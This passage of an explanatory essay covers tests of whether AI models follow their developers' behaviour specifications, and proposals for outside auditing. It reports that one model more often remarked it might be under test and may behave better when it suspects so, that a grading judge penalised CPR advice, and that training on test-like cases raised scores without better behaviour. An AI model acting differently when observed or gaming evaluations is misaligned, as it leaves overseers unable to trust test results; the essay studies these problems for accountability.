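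Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) instead looked for problems by writing more than 300,000 requests that set one principle against another and comparing how models from several companies responded. They reported thousands of cases in which the specification contradicted itself or was open to interpretation. The two totals aren't comparable, since many requests can expose the same flaw. Xie and colleagues also warn that models may disagree because of their training rather than the text, and that a real flaw will stay hidden if all the models resolve it the same way.

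### Do models follow these documents?

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a company's model follows the company's own document, as judged by a model from the same company, which is a modest standard. The researchers wrote 20 test prompts for each statement in the documents. Anthropic's model complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

Ranking the companies on these figures would be unwise because each model was tested against a different document. Google's was a 2022 set of rules for a research chatbot called Sparrow, and those rules may not apply to its current models. All the models tested are now several generations old.

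The judges also made mistakes, including one that is common when translating instructions into rules. OpenAI's document asks models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to offer only generic advice with a disclaimer. When several models explained how to perform CPR on someone who needed it, the judges marked them down for being too specific. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the judges followed the narrow wording and missed its purpose. A company that used such a judge to train its models could teach them to withhold first-aid instructions.

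OpenAI published its own test in March 2026. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one of them, a developer has set up a bot that may only ever reply with a single haiku, and a user asks it for three. The Model Spec gives the developer's instruction priority, so the right response is one haiku. The results were as follows:

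| Model | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses and also received the highest score. That could be a coincidence, but shared errors would produce this kind of result, because a model that misreads a clause when it answers may misread it again when it grades. As precautions, OpenAI paired each prompt with a short guide to what counts as compliance, and people compared the verdicts reached using the guides with their own on sample responses.

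Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The prompts are simple everyday requests without tricks, and the score gives a trivial clause the same weight as a vital one. The older models were also at a disadvantage because the document had changed since their training.

Anthropic reports in its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5 that the model scored particularly high on adherence to the company's constitution. According to its summary for Claude Sonnet 5, that model followed the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 did but was significantly more likely than earlier models to remark that it might be in a test. This is a reason for caution in relying on such tests, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, as a person might. A policy engine doesn't have this problem, since it applies the same code whether or not anyone is checking.

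### How far the training carries

No test can cover every conversation, so it matters a great deal whether a model applies a principle in situations its training didn't include. The results of Anthropic's 2026 research on this are mixed.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained an older Claude model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The model's own misconduct in a set of fictional dilemmas fell to almost nothing, even though the test was quite different from the training, since the model had to act rather than advise someone else. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

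Training on cases that resembled the test was less successful, because it improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Revising a translated rule until it passes has the same problem. A developer could report a higher adherence score after such training even if the model behaved no better elsewhere, so outside auditors need tests that the developer has never seen.

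### Proposals for outside scrutiny

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Under Measure 7.1, companies that sign must tell the EU's AI Office how they intend a model to behave. That includes the principles it should follow, how it should rank them, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation).

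A company can disclose how it intends its model to behave without showing that the model behaves that way. Chan concludes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that companies could have a duty to document adherence to a principle if it relates to one of the large-scale risks in the code, such as harmful manipulation. For other principles, they probably have no such duty. A company might therefore tell the AI Office that its model should obey the law without ever having to report how often it does.

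Chan would have developers go further and, for each behaviour in their document, publish test results or explain why they hadn't tested it. They would also report how models behave after release, describe serious violations, and say who in the company is responsible for adherence. Some of this resembles the record for a translated rule. One proposal would let outsiders verify a later change, using special hardware to confirm that the system prompt in use matches the published one. This might have helped in a case Chan mentions from July 2025, when an unauthorised change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to make frequent antisemitic comments.

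All this would still leave the company reporting on itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims, with secure access to nonpublic information. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Auditors would have to state the level so that readers wouldn't mistake a brief audit for a thorough investigation.

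Some outside testing already takes place. Anthropic's summary of tests on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that findings from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, were consistent with one of the company's own assessments. Readers of the summary therefore rely on Anthropic's account of what METR found. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

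An auditor's report could be more informative if it separated the conclusion from the evidence. For example, the auditor might report that a translated rule seems correct but that the tests included no customer the rule should have allowed.

### Objections to auditing

Companies can reasonably object to giving outsiders full access, because details of their training are valuable to competitors and a list of what they monitor could help attackers avoid detection. The usual answer is to show sensitive material to the auditor and publish only the conclusions. Readers then have to trust the auditor's account of the evidence, so the auditor's independence matters a great deal.

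Secrecy is a weaker objection to auditing translated rules. An auditor can check the bank's transfer cap without seeing inside the model. The audit requires the instruction, the code and the test cases, all of which the bank can supply. If the vendor wants to protect its prompt, it could show the prompt to the auditor in confidence.

Cost is a more serious problem for a firm with thousands of rules, but an auditor doesn't have to read them all. If 4% of an insurer's rules are wrong, a random sample of 74 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor still has to recognise the error, and finding one doesn't locate the rest, but it may be enough to justify a fuller check. Models can do some of the work cheaply. Xie and colleagues spent about $11 for each inconsistency they confirmed, although people had to sort the five real conflicts from eight false alarms.

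Auditors may also go easy on the companies they depend on. A company that pays for an audit can choose a friendlier auditor next time, and a company that grants free access can withdraw it. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor and paying it from a fee that all the companies share. The auditor should also be free to publish without the company's approval. However, few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to.

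Finally, auditing can become mere form-filling. The airline's faulty translation had passed its pipeline's checks and would have looked fine on a form. Auditors can guard against this by choosing some of their own cases, including ones the rule ought to allow, and asking the rule owner for the answers before they look at the code.

Chan raises the related worry that pressure to report good scores will lead AI developers to write vaguer principles or leave out the difficult ones. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), the paper on the 300,000 requests, the grading model's prompt allows a verdict of "ambiguous", besides compliant and non-compliant, when the document doesn't settle the matter. Auditors could expose vagueness by publishing the share of ambiguous verdicts for each principle. If a company blurred its wording to avoid failures,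 that share would probably go up.
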